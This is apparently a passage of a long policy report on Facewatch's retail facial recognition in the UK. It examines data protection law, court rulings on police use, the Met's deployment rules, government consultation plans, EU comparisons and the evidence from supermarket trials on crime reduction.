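Once a force receives the data for law enforcement, it becomes a controller in its own right under Part 3 of the 2018 Act. It needs a law enforcement purpose, must keep the data accurate and secure, and must not keep it longer than necessary. It must distinguish, as far as possible, facts from opinions and suspects from people with convictions. An officer could breach that rule by copying "known offender" from an alert into a police record about a man who had never been convicted.

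Looking at the picture is ordinary processing, but running it through facial recognition is "sensitive" processing, for which Part 3 requires additional safeguards, according to the ICO's *Law enforcement processing*. If the force wanted to put the picture on its own live watchlist, it could not assume the picture was suitable because a retailer was allowed to hold it. The College of Policing tells forces to consider where an image came from and the legal basis on which it was obtained, and to record the source.

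If Facewatch corrected or erased an entry, the UK GDPR would generally require it to tell any force that had received the data. The Met's unapproved use of Auror suggests that a force may not know which of its officers have a copy.

### Decided and undecided

| Question | The ICO's published position |
|---|---|
| Is preventing shop crime a legitimate interest? | Yes |
| Can the law allow biometric data for that purpose? | Yes, if the conditions are met |
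| Was Facewatch complying in February 2022? | No |
| Did it need to take enforcement action in March 2023? | No, on the information Facewatch had provided |
| Is each retailer's use necessary and proportionate? | Each use must be judged on its own merits |
| Did B&M and Facewatch break the law in Long's case? | No reported decision |
| Are Facewatch Live and the police alert lawful? | No published finding |

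The network has also grown since the ICO examined it. Biometric Update reported that Facewatch was in nearly 400 shops in mid-2023, and the company now claims to be in thousands. A larger network scans more innocent people and gives a false entry wider consequences, so a balance that satisfied the ICO in 2023 might not satisfy it today.

### Facewatch's certificates and its data protection officer

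Facewatch also cites its certificate of compliance with the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which it received from Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, before the ICO closed its case. The certificate is evidence that Facewatch's live facial recognition met the code's requirements at that time, when the police alert did not yet exist.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks whether it has a working system for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems. Facewatch's certificate would be evidence of organised management. It would not establish that 99.98% of alerts identify the right person or that an accusation is true, and it would not replace the legal tests. Its relevance to the police alert would depend on whether the audit covered that feature.

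In May 2026 Facewatch gained accreditation from Secured by Design, a police-owned crime prevention scheme that had approved its reporting service years earlier. Biometric Update reported that Hazel Gross, a development officer at the scheme, praised Facewatch's "truly unique facial recognition system". The accreditation shows that a police body regards the product as useful against crime. Nick Fisher presented it as a sign of independent scrutiny, but police forces may receive Facewatch's alerts, so the police-owned scheme is not an independent judge of whether they should. The scheme has not published a test of the system's accuracy.

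That month Facewatch also appointed Dean Armstrong KC, a data protection barrister, as its data protection officer, a role the law requires at companies that process biometric data on this scale. The officer must be able to act independently and report to the most senior managers, and people can contact him about their rights. Armstrong's expertise may well improve Facewatch's decisions, but his statement that the company has consistently taken care to follow the letter and spirit of the law is less useful as evidence, because he works for Facewatch and the ICO found otherwise in 2022.

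The data protection officer should advise on the impact assessment for the police alert. The assessment should set out who can trigger an alert, what the police receive and why a shop alert is not enough. Facewatch does not have to publish it, but retailers and police forces would learn more about the alert's legality from a version without commercially sensitive details than from any of the certificates.

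## Rules for police facial recognition and the gap for private systems

The data protection laws that govern Facewatch also bind the police, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that a police force scanning faces in public also needs clear, published rules on whom it may look for and where. Shops face no such requirement, so if a force acted on Facewatch's alerts, its officers would be responding to a system that does not have to meet the standard for police cameras.

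### What the courts require of the police

The requirement comes from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life against interference by "a public authority". Any interference must be "in accordance with the law", which means people must be able to find the rules and roughly predict how officials will apply them. Facewatch is a private company, so a shopper can't challenge its cameras on this ground in the way a passer-by can challenge the cameras on a police van.

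Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, brought the 2020 case against South Wales Police, although he was not on its watchlist and no officer had stopped him. The Court of Appeal decided that the force's documents left officers too much freedom. It accepted that the watchlist could include suspects and people wanted on warrants, but objected to a further category, "other persons where intelligence is required", because an officer could fit almost anyone into it. The force also had no criteria for choosing where to put its cameras.

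The court also found that South Wales Police had breached the legal duty of public bodies to consider equality, because it had not done enough to find out whether its software treated people differently by race or sex. The supplier had kept the details confidential, but the judges held that this did not release the force from its duty. A force that accepted Facewatch's alerts would probably face the same problem, since there is no public independent test of the company's system.

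Bridges lost his argument that scanning him was disproportionate. The judges thought the effect on a passer-by was negligible, and said it did not become more serious because many other people had the same experience. That seems to help Facewatch, which also scans a crowd to find a few people. But the court considered it a "crucial" safeguard that the police system deleted unmatched people's data almost instantly, before anyone could look at it. Facewatch lacks that safeguard because it keeps door images for a week and staff can look through them.

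In April 2026 the High Court applied the Bridges ruling to the Metropolitan Police. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), it dismissed a challenge by Shaun Thompson, whom officers had wrongly stopped near London Bridge, and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch. The cameras had matched Thompson to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail on an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The officers had doubted that they had the right man. The Met paid to settle Thompson's claim over the stop, and the court ruled only on the policy the force adopted afterwards, in September 2024.

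The judges found that the new policy answered the questions of who and where, and that its chain of command was "a far cry" from one officer acting on a whim. The claimants had objected that police could identify crime hotspots from "operational experience". According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges took this to mean the force's collective knowledge, used with crime data, not an officer's hunch.

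The claimants chose not to argue that the Met's scanning was disproportionate, so the ruling does not establish that it is proportionate. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, an article on the media law blog Inforrm, Page (2026) notes that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

### A police camera and a shop camera

The Metropolitan Police's policy is the best one to compare with Facewatch because a court has examined it in detail. The force had expected to publish an updated version by March 2026, so some details may have changed. In April, however, the judges still described the September 2024 version as current.

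| | Metropolitan Police deployment | Facewatch match that summons police |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the list | Police, for each deployment | Shop staff and Facewatch; it is not known who selects the "most serious" |
| Who authorises the scanning | An authorising officer, each time | The retailer and Facewatch, when they install the system |
| Where | Crime or missing-person hotspots, certain events and sites, or a place where police expect a particular person | Any participating shop |
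| How long the cameras run | For one operation | Potentially whenever the shop is open |
| How long the list lasts | No more than 24 hours | Usually 12 months from the last incident, or two years for violence |
| Notice | Usually online in advance, with signs and officers on site | Signs at the shop and a privacy notice |
| What is public | The policy and impact assessments | The privacy notice and total alerts, but not the criteria for police alerts |
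| Outside scrutiny | ICO audits and the courts | ICO investigations and possible court claims |

Before each deployment, an officer has to complete a form and supply assessments of the effects on privacy, equality and the local community. The authorising officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. A commander can stop the operation at any time. Facewatch and its retailers also have to assess the risks, but they don't need anyone's approval to use the cameras each day.

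The Met's limits on where it can use facial recognition still allow many locations. The force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon can count as a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Up to half of the hexagons could qualify if none were in the top quarter on both measures, and police can also put cameras on access routes up to about 300 metres from a hotspot. The judges accepted this because a power can be broad without being arbitrary. But the Met still has to justify each place it chooses, whereas Facewatch could scan customers every day in a suburb that would never qualify as a hotspot.

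The 24-hour limit on police watchlists also offers limited protection, because the police keep the original photographs and can list the same person again the next day. But they have to rebuild the list, which gives them a chance to leave out someone whose case has collapsed. That person could remain on Facewatch's list for months unless somebody told the company. Facewatch's rule is stricter on one point, because the Met can keep CCTV footage from a deployment for 31 days, although it blurs unmatched faces for anyone watching.

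The Met puts signs outside the area where its cameras can recognise faces, so that people can read them before their faces are scanned. The government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, describes telling the public about the cameras as a duty. Facewatch relies on signs at shop entrances, and shoppers can avoid the camera only by staying out of the shop.

The Met also had to give the court its error figures. Between January and 10 September 2024, it had one false alert for every 33,435 faces scanned, and 2.1% of its alerts were false. It raised its match threshold in July, and from 11 September to the end of the year none of its 453 alerts was false. In roughly the first nine months of 2025 it had 12 false alerts, four of which led to no contact with the person. Facewatch has never said how many faces it scans for each false alert.

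The ICO's audits have found weaknesses in police compliance. In August 2025 it found that South Wales and Gwent police were complying with data protection law but needed better documentation and training, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Public or Private Eye?* (2025). Its August 2026 report on five forces found that compliance was inconsistent and made 107 recommendations, about 21 per force, according to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO wanted clearer records of where personal information came from and who received it, which a force would need if it took data from Facewatch.

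Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras before the ICO's auditors arrived because it had found possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A force that lost confidence in Facewatch could stop responding to its alerts but could not switch off the shops' cameras.

### Could the police have made the same list?

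The police could put many of the people Facewatch calls serious offenders on their own watchlists. When the Met uses facial recognition at a crime hotspot, it can list someone it is looking for and has reasonable grounds to suspect of a relevant offence. Theft and violence can both be relevant offences, so a police watchlist need not be limited to murderers and rapists. If a man threatens a cashier in Lewisham with a bottle and she reports him, the Met may be able to list him even if he has not been charged or convicted.

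Facewatch also uses reasonable suspicion, but the shop must hold that suspicion. The police would have no grounds to list a man just because a retailer had barred him, or because a guard had reported him for disorder that broke no law. They could not list him as a suspect if nobody had told them about the incident, and they should not if they had investigated and stopped looking for him.

The bigger difference is where the police could search. Even if the Met listed the man from Lewisham, it could not look for him in every participating shop in London every day. Outside hotspots, events and protected sites, it would need specific intelligence that he was likely to be in a particular place. A police alert would give the Met the benefit of cameras it could not install under its own policy, even for people it could have listed itself.

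Critics can therefore argue that a force would be relying on a company to do what the courts would not let it do itself. South Wales Police could not put "other persons where intelligence is required" on a watchlist because the phrase was too vague. "The most serious offenders" is no clearer, and a force that promised to respond to everyone in that category would be letting a company decide who its officers looked for.

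The opposing argument is that police act on information from the public all the time, and people don't need a published policy to call 999. The shop scans its customers for its own purposes, under data protection law, and the police learn only about the person it recognises. Police already have common law powers to obtain and store information to prevent crime. If officers refused the alert, shop staff would have less protection and customers would still be scanned.

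The second argument is convincing for a single warning about a dangerous man, but less so for a standing agreement under which a force receives every match in a category, because the force has then decided in general whom it will respond to. Bridges suggests that the force should publish its criteria for that. A court might demand less detail than for police cameras, since receiving one alert is less intrusive than scanning a crowd, but it is hard to see why a force would need to keep the criteria secret.

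A police force that checks the list more carefully might also have to follow more rules. If an officer reviewed every entry before it could trigger an alert, the list would look much more like a police watchlist, and the shop's cameras would look more like part of a police operation. The force might then have to justify where the cameras were and how long they ran. These possible obligations are a reason to limit the arrangement to a short list of people and shops, but not a good reason to skip the review.

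The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, part of the national guidance, warns forces that even an openly used camera system can become covert surveillance, which has its own law and authorisation process. If police asked Facewatch to look out for a particular suspect and the shop's signs did not mention the police, the force would have to consider whether it needed that authorisation.

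No court has ruled on the use of shops' facial recognition systems to alert police. The Met's policy governs cameras that the force deploys, so it does not obviously apply to alerts from a shop. In the 2026 case, the judges declined to consider what might follow if police linked facial recognition to CCTV systems, because that "would involve speculation".

### The government's plans for police and shops

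On 4 December 2025 the government began consulting on a new law. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) gives the example of a Croydon resident, who would have to read four pieces of legislation, national guidance and the force's own documents to understand the cameras on the high street. The proposed law would cover only law enforcement. Shops would stay under data protection law, with the ICO as their main regulator, although ministers would consider whether businesses should "have due regard" to the new rules.

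Several respondents wanted the law to go further. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics and promotes the government's code for surveillance cameras. His *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) argued that the law should also cover private bodies that use the technology to prevent crime. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the rules to depend on what a system is for, so that they would cover a shop acting for law enforcement purposes.

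The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, called in May 2025 for a "comprehensive legal framework" for biometric systems, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. A law that covered only the police would not be comprehensive, because shops use biometric systems too.

Page (2026) argues in *Two cameras two rules* that rules for facial recognition should cover private users as well as police, because police and retailers both scan people in public places. Police can arrest people, whereas shops can only throw them out. That difference is a reasonable argument for stricter rules on police when shops don't share their alerts, but a much weaker one when a match can bring officers to the shop.

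The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and the government had promised to respond within 12 weeks. In May, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included a Police Reform Bill with a framework for "law enforcement use" and a single expert regulator, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026). The government had still not responded in July, when Lord Foster, chair of the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why it was taking so long. When a committee member also pressed her on shops, she said, "It's not an unregulated space," as quoted in Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026).

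She was right about that, since data protection law applies to shops. But the Court of Appeal had found the same kind of law insufficient for the police, and her answer did not explain why it should be enough for a shop whose alerts go to them.

The response came on 4 November, almost nine months after the consultation closed. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a law for police and other public bodies, with an independent body to check compliance. It also promises measures to make police and private practice consistent. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says there will be a separate "legal code" for businesses, including shops, that use the technology against crime.

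The government has therefore moved some way towards its critics, but the main framework would still not cover private users. It has not said what would happen to a shop that broke the code, whereas the new watchdog could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a police force from using facial recognition. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the business code but asked how the government would enforce it and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

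When he wrote that, on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. Biometric Update had said in July that Mahmood had "introduced" the bill, which seems to have been a mistake.

The framework would cover police and other public bodies in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Scotland already has a biometrics commissioner and a statutory code for police use of biometrics, but that code does not cover retailers. It is unclear whether the new business code would apply to Scottish shops that use Facewatch.

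Separate rules for how police and shops use facial recognition could also leave police alerts covered by neither. If a shop's camera picked out a man and officers came to question him, the force could say that it had not used facial recognition, and the shop could say that it had not decided what the officers did. To prevent this, the law would have to cover receiving matches as well as making them. It could require a force to publish which companies' matches it accepts and how many turn out to be wrong.

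The proposed police law would also require facial recognition to be "intelligence led", so officers could use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. If the business code included a similar test, a supermarket that sees the same thieves every week might pass easily, but a garden centre with one theft a year would struggle to justify scanning every customer. The Home Office has not said whether the code will include such a test. It wants shops' use of the technology to complement police work, which suggests it expects more cooperation of this kind.

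### Is private facial recognition banned in the rest of Europe?

There is no Europe-wide ban on private live facial recognition. People who say there is one are confusing the EU's AI Act, which restricts police, with data protection decisions against particular shops.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited live facial recognition in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions. Police can use it to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They also need a national law that permits it and, except in emergencies, approval from a judge or an independent authority. The list of crimes includes armed robbery but not ordinary shop theft. A deployment to find shoplifters, which the Met's policy can allow, would therefore be illegal in an EU country.

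The ban covers police and anyone acting on their behalf. It would not normally cover a supermarket in Lyon that scanned customers for its own security, although the Act would class the system as high-risk and data protection law would still apply. If the supermarket looked for people the police had chosen and sent the matches to the police, it would be much harder to argue that it was not acting on their behalf. Facewatch's police alert might therefore raise a problem under the AI Act that its shop alerts would not.

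Data protection law is the bigger obstacle for EU shops. The EU's GDPR restricts biometric data as the UK's version does, and its exception for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law. Many EU countries have nothing as broad as the UK's condition for preventing unlawful acts. This is largely why Spain's regulator could fine the supermarket chain Mercadona. In 2020 the Dutch regulator formally warned a supermarket over its facial recognition. It said the Dutch exception for security was meant for places such as nuclear power stations, and that preventing shoplifting did not come close to qualifying.

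The EU has no EU-wide ban on private facial recognition. In 2019 Denmark's regulator allowed the football club Brøndby to scan fans at its stadium for people banned from matches. But a retailer that copied Facewatch's model would probably break the law in Spain or the Netherlands because of national law and regulators' decisions there.

The AI Act may not be a good model for Britain. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe and wants tighter limits on the police, calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable" in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*. Copying the Act would also leave most shop cameras to data protection law, which already governs them.

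## Whether the system reduces crime

A shop that scans every customer must be able to show that the scanning helps prevent crime. The best evidence comes from a supermarket trial in New Zealand, where shop alerts cut serious incidents by an estimated 16%. Facewatch and Sainsbury's report much larger effects but have not published enough for anyone to check them. Nobody has published results for police alerts.

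### How much shop theft there is

Police in England and Wales recorded 519,516 shoplifting offences in the year to June 2026, 2% fewer than the year before, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). But the fall may already be over. The annual total fell from 509,566 in the year to December 2025 to 507,086 in the year to March 2026, then rose in the year to June. Unless police also revised earlier figures, they recorded about 12,400 more offences in April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

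Some of the fall in recorded shoplifting also comes from a change in how police record offences. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified that if a thief uses or threatens violence against shop staff, even to get away, police should record a robbery of business property. Those robberies rose by 67% to 31,089. Shoplifting and business robbery together came to about 550,000 offences in both years. The policing minister reported a 2% fall in the combined figure in *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's Letter* (Jones, 2026), but she was writing in August, before the June data came out.

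Retailers' own surveys give far higher numbers:

| Count | Period | Thefts | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, England and Wales | Year to June 2026 | 519,516 | Offences that police recorded |
| British Retail Consortium (BRC), 2025 survey | September 2023 to August 2024 | 20.4 million | An estimate for the whole industry, scaled up from a sample of retailers |
| BRC, 2026 survey | September 2024 to August 2025 | 5.5 million | "Detected" incidents |
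| Association of Convenience Stores | 2025 | 5.8 million | Thefts from convenience stores only |

The gap exists mainly because police can count only the thefts they hear about. In the BRC's *Crime survey report 2025* (2025), 90% of retailers listed the belief that nothing would come of it among their top two reasons for not reporting crime. According to Rowe's *BRC report*, retailers in the following year's survey reported about 15% of incidents to the police, who attended 31% of those, or roughly one in 20 of all incidents.

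The drop in the BRC's total from 20.4 million to 5.5 million almost certainly reflects a changed method, because police records show no sign of a 73% fall in theft in a year. Convenience Store (2026) reported a survey in which thefts from convenience stores fell by only 6%, from 6.2 million to 5.8 million, which is still more than the BRC's new total for the whole industry.

The BRC's other figures fell too. Losses from theft went from £2.2 billion to nearly £400 million, and spending on crime prevention from £1.8 billion to £985 million, even though the BRC credits "sustained investment by retailers" for the progress it sees. BRC (2026) said in its announcement that it had "updated" the survey, but did not explain how the theft measure changed. Both the BRC and *British Retail Consortium publishes 2026 Retail Crime Report* (Sims, 2026) use the word "detected", which suggests that the new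 figure leaves out thefts that nobody noticed at the time. The BRC also did not celebrate a collapse in theft, as it surely would have if it believed one had happened.

So neither supporters nor critics of facial recognition can use the two BRC totals to show what happened to theft as the cameras spread.

### Do a few people commit most of it?

Facewatch, citing the Metropolitan Police, says that a small number of prolific offenders are responsible for much of the problem. The force reported in *Met and retailers urge government to fast-track justice for repeat shoplifters* that 104 people were linked to 4,389 shoplifting offences over two financial years, an average of 42 each, or one every two and a half weeks. These offences made up almost a third of all the incidents in which police identified a suspect.

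Police don't identify a suspect in most cases, though. According to the same release, London shoplifting fell by 3.7% last year, or around 3,500 offences, which implies about 186,000 recorded offences over the two years. The 104 people account for a little over 2% of those.

These 104 people probably commit between 2% and a third of shop theft in London. Some of the unsolved thefts must be theirs, since retrospective facial recognition linked a single suspect to 52 of them in one case. But prolific offenders are likely to be over-represented among the people police identify, because guards and officers get to know them and each new theft is another chance to get a clear picture. The figures do not show that these 104 people commit most shop theft in London.

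Repeat offenders committed 47.1% of recorded retail crime incidents between 2023 and 2025 at Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group that trialled facial recognition, according to its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The share was 58% in the stores that use facial recognition, but those stores may have had more repeat offending to begin with, or their cameras may have made it easier to connect one person's incidents. A "repeat offender" could be someone with two incidents, so the figures are better evidence that many thieves come back than that a few people do most of the stealing.

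Facewatch's alerts can only stop people on its watchlist, so their effect on crime depends heavily on the share of a shop's incidents those people commit. If they commit half, the system recognises them 85% of the time, and staff prevent half of the incidents in which someone is recognised, the shop's incidents would fall by about 21%. If they commit only a tenth, the fall would be about 4%. Signs at the door might also deter some other thieves, but a very large fall would require the watchlist to include the people who commit a very large share of the incidents.

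### Two supermarket trials

In January 2026 Sainsbury's announced that "theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour" had fallen by 46% in its trial stores, and that 92% of offenders did not return. A larger and better-designed trial by Foodstuffs North Island found a smaller effect.

| | Sainsbury's | Foodstuffs North Island |
|---|---|---|
| Stores | Two: Sydenham and Bath Oldfield Park | 25 |
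| Period | Planned as eight weeks from September 2025; the dates behind the 46% are unpublished | 8 February to 7 September 2024 |
| Comparison group | None published | Control stores without facial recognition |
| Outcome | Four kinds of incident combined, with no published definitions | Serious harm, such as assault, verbal abuse and disorderly conduct |
| Number of incidents | Unpublished | About 115 avoided, by the latest estimate |
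| Evaluator | None named | Scarlatti, an analytics firm |
| Result | 46% fall | Estimated 16% fall |

Without the number of incidents, readers cannot judge whether the Sainsbury's result could be chance. A 46% fall could be a drop from 13 incidents to seven, which could easily happen in two shops if one persistent thief went to prison. It could also be a drop from 1,300 to 702, which chance would not explain, but the time of year, an extra guard or a change in how staff log incidents might. The type of incident also matters, because a shop with 46% fewer minor thefts and just as many assaults would not be much safer to work in.

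The 92% figure has a similar problem, because some offenders would have stayed away even without the cameras. Sainsbury's would need to know how many people usually return to a shop within the same period after staff catch them. An offender who returned in a mask and wasn't recognised would presumably count as not having returned.

Facewatch claims that retailers using its system have reduced repeat offending by "up to 70 per cent", Asian Trader reported. "Up to" refers to the best result, and the company did not give an average or say how it calculated the figure.

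### What happened in New Zealand

The Foodstuffs system scanned faces almost 226 million times, counting repeat scans of the same person, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). They did not confirm the other 534, almost a third, so the trial relied heavily on human checks. Foodstuffs requires two trained employees to verify a match before anyone acts on it. Even so, the company acknowledged one well-reported misidentification and four cases in which staff worked out who a customer was only after speaking to them.

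About half of the alerts led staff to approach the person. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that Scarlatti attributed about half of the 16% reduction to those approaches. The rest may have come from the signs, from staff being more watchful, or from offenders shopping elsewhere. On these figures, staff avoided roughly one serious incident for every 15 people they approached, and the stores avoided one for every two million face scans.

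The 16% reduction is a rough estimate. If the 115 avoided incidents were 16% of the expected total, the trial stores had about 600 incidents instead of about 720. If the control stores had a similar number, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 6% to 25% given chance alone, and differences between the two groups of stores would widen that range. The commissioner's summary does not give a margin of error or the number of control stores, or explain how Foodstuffs chose them. Published estimates of the incidents avoided have also changed, from 130 when the trial ended to about 100 in the final evaluation and then 115 in the company's 2026 assessment.

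Still, the effect seems to have lasted. Scarlatti estimates that, up to the start of July 2026, the system reduced serious harm by 13%, shoplifting by 23% and breaches of trespass notices by 31%. Foodstuffs North Island published these estimates in its privacy assessment. If the system had worked only because it was new, its effect would probably have faded more in over two years. The commissioner's inquiry covered only the original trial, so the later figures have not had the same outside scrutiny.

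New Zealand's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the Foodstuffs trial complied with the country's Privacy Act and was effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. He also called for "a degree of caution", because the software came from overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population, including Māori and Pacific people. In a guest post for a civil liberties group, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen put more weight on the accuracy problems in Webster's full report. Foodstuffs has since raised its match threshold from 90% to 93%, slightly above what Webster recommended.

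The result does not apply directly to Facewatch. Each Foodstuffs store keeps its watchlist to itself, whereas Facewatch's customers share theirs. Sharing might prevent more crime, but it also spreads false accusations, and the New Zealand trial can't show whether the extra prevention would justify that harm. Foodstuffs stores also list people for stealing only if they took or tried to take high-value items, so a dispute over a packet of tablets should not put anyone on a list.

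A sister company, Foodstuffs South Island, began its own trial in three Christchurch supermarkets in late October 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*, the company considers teenagers the worst repeat offenders but will not put them on the watchlist. Facewatch also leaves out most under-18s. There are good reasons to protect children this way, but it means neither system can do much about their thefts.

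### Why simple comparisons mislead

The number of alerts measures how much shops use the system, not how much crime it prevents. Suppose 1,000 shops each have one alert a day, and a year later 2,000 shops each have 0.6. The total has risen by 20%, even though listed people visit each shop 40% less often. The total would also rise if the system deterred nobody and thieves came back every day. Alerts per shop would be more informative, especially with a record of what happened after each one.

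Without control stores, a before-and-after comparison in the Foodstuffs trial could have made facial recognition look useful or harmful, depending on the months chosen. Across all Foodstuffs North Island stores, most of which had no facial recognition, recorded crime fell by 8% between the first and second quarters of 2024. From July to September, it was 41% higher than a year earlier, according to the company's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*.

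Shops are also likely to install cameras after an unusually bad spell. A shop that averages 20 incidents a month might sign up after a month with 30. If the next month is an ordinary one, incidents fall by a third even if the cameras have no effect. This effect, called regression to the mean, could have inflated the Sainsbury's result if the chain picked Sydenham and Oldfield Park because of recent trouble. Sainsbury's has not explained why it picked them.

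Jones told the Lords committee that Opal, the police intelligence unit, had reported a 73% reduction in offending among the gangs it targeted in 2025. Police tend to target gangs when they are most active, so some of them would probably have slowed down anyway. Arrests and prison sentences must explain part of the drop, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much.

Displacement means that crime moves instead of stopping. A man whom staff turn away from the Sydenham Sainsbury's may steal from the chemist down the road instead. Sainsbury's would correctly record one fewer theft, even though the neighbourhood had as many as before. He might also send a friend, cover his face or come when no guard is on duty. Thefts at nearby shops can also fall, if he stops stealing on that street altogether. Sainsbury's expanded the system in London in January partly to learn how it works when several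 stores in one area adopt it together. It could learn from this whether thieves move from one Sainsbury's to another, but it would need other retailers' figures to see whether they switch to other supermarkets.

Changes in reporting can raise or lower recorded crime. In Scotland, recorded shop thefts rose by 15% to more than 50,000, and the Scottish Retail Consortium attributed the increase to better reporting, according to Convenience Store. Facewatch Live makes reporting easier, so crime might appear to rise in the shops that use it. But staff who have to write a witness statement for every watchlist entry might stop recording small incidents, which would make crime appear to fall.

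### Evidence for police alerts

There are no published figures on arrests, response times, injuries or wrongful stops from Facewatch's police alerts. The Foodstuffs result cannot replace these figures, because it came mainly from changes inside the shop, and Foodstuffs told shoppers that employees, not police, respond to its alerts.

The Met's analysis of its 104 prolific shoplifters gives some reason to doubt that faster arrests alone would reduce crime much. Each had committed at least 31 offences before receiving a custodial sentence, and 97% kept offending while their cases were in progress. An alert might have got them arrested sooner, but many would soon have been back in the shops. The Sentencing Act 2026 also created a presumption that courts should suspend prison sentences of 12 months or less, although they can still jail people who breach court orders.

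Police alerts look more promising for enforcing those orders. The Met, the BRC and the Retail Trust, a charity for shop workers, want stronger enforcement and fast-track hearings within about 72 hours of a charge. With those changes, a match at the door could lead to a quick hearing for someone a court has barred from the shop. The alert could then help stop that person, provided the rest of the system worked.

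The police time needed depends on how many people qualify for police alerts. If one in ten of June's shop alerts had gone to the police, and each had taken two officers 45 minutes, forces would have spent about 285 officer-hours a day on them. At one in a thousand, they would have spent about three officer-hours a day.

The government is developing a Prolific Retail Offenders Pilot, which will combine enforcement with help for problems such as drug use and unstable housing. If the pilot reduces theft more cheaply than sending officers to facial recognition matches, the case for police alerts would be weaker, even if the alerts also reduced theft.

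### How to test it fairly

A trial would need to separate the effect of alerting the guard from the effect of alerting the police. An independent evaluator could group shops due to get Facewatch by town centre, then randomly assign each group to a year of no live facial recognition, shop alerts only, or shop alerts plus police alerts about the most serious category. Staff in every shop could still dial 999. With enough groups, random assignment would spread badly hit shops evenly across the three conditions, so regression to the mean would affect each condition equally.

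| Outcome | How to measure it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts | Regular stock counts of a fixed set of often-stolen products | Relying on staff reports, which may rise or fall with the new system |
| Injuries to staff | Accident books, sick leave and anonymous surveys | Combining injuries with verbal abuse |
| Arrests | Police records, followed through to charge, conviction or release | Counting arrests that would have happened without an alert |
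| Wrongful stops | Independent review of every police stop and a random sample of confrontations by shop staff | Counting only the people who complain |
| Police time | Dispatch records, from the alert until officers are free again | Ignoring delays to other emergency calls |

Reviewers of wrongful stops would need to check the original accusation as well as the face match. They should also contact people stopped by shops or police, since many would not know how to complain.

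To detect displacement, the evaluator would collect the same theft data from nearby shops outside the trial. Police-recorded crime for the area would be a useful check but a poor substitute, because shops report so few thefts to the police.

The trial would have to be large enough to measure injuries, which are rare. The BRC counted 16 violent incidents per 1,000 workers in its 2025 survey, so a shop with 100 staff might have 1.6 a year, and not all of them would injure anyone. A good chance of detecting a 16% fall in violent incidents would require about 350 such shops in each of the three groups, and more if violence clusters in particular towns. Detecting the same fall in injuries would require more still. Facewatch claims to be in thousands of stores, so a trial of that size is possible, but no single retailer is likely to run it. Measuring theft would require far fewer shops.

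The evaluator should publish the plan before the trial starts, including the definition of a "most serious" offender and the number of wrongful stops that would end the trial early. Sainsbury's could learn a good deal about shop alerts with much less effort by drawing lots for the order in which stores get the cameras. It plans to add up to 150 stores before Christmas, and those still waiting would serve as the control group that its first trial apparently lacked.
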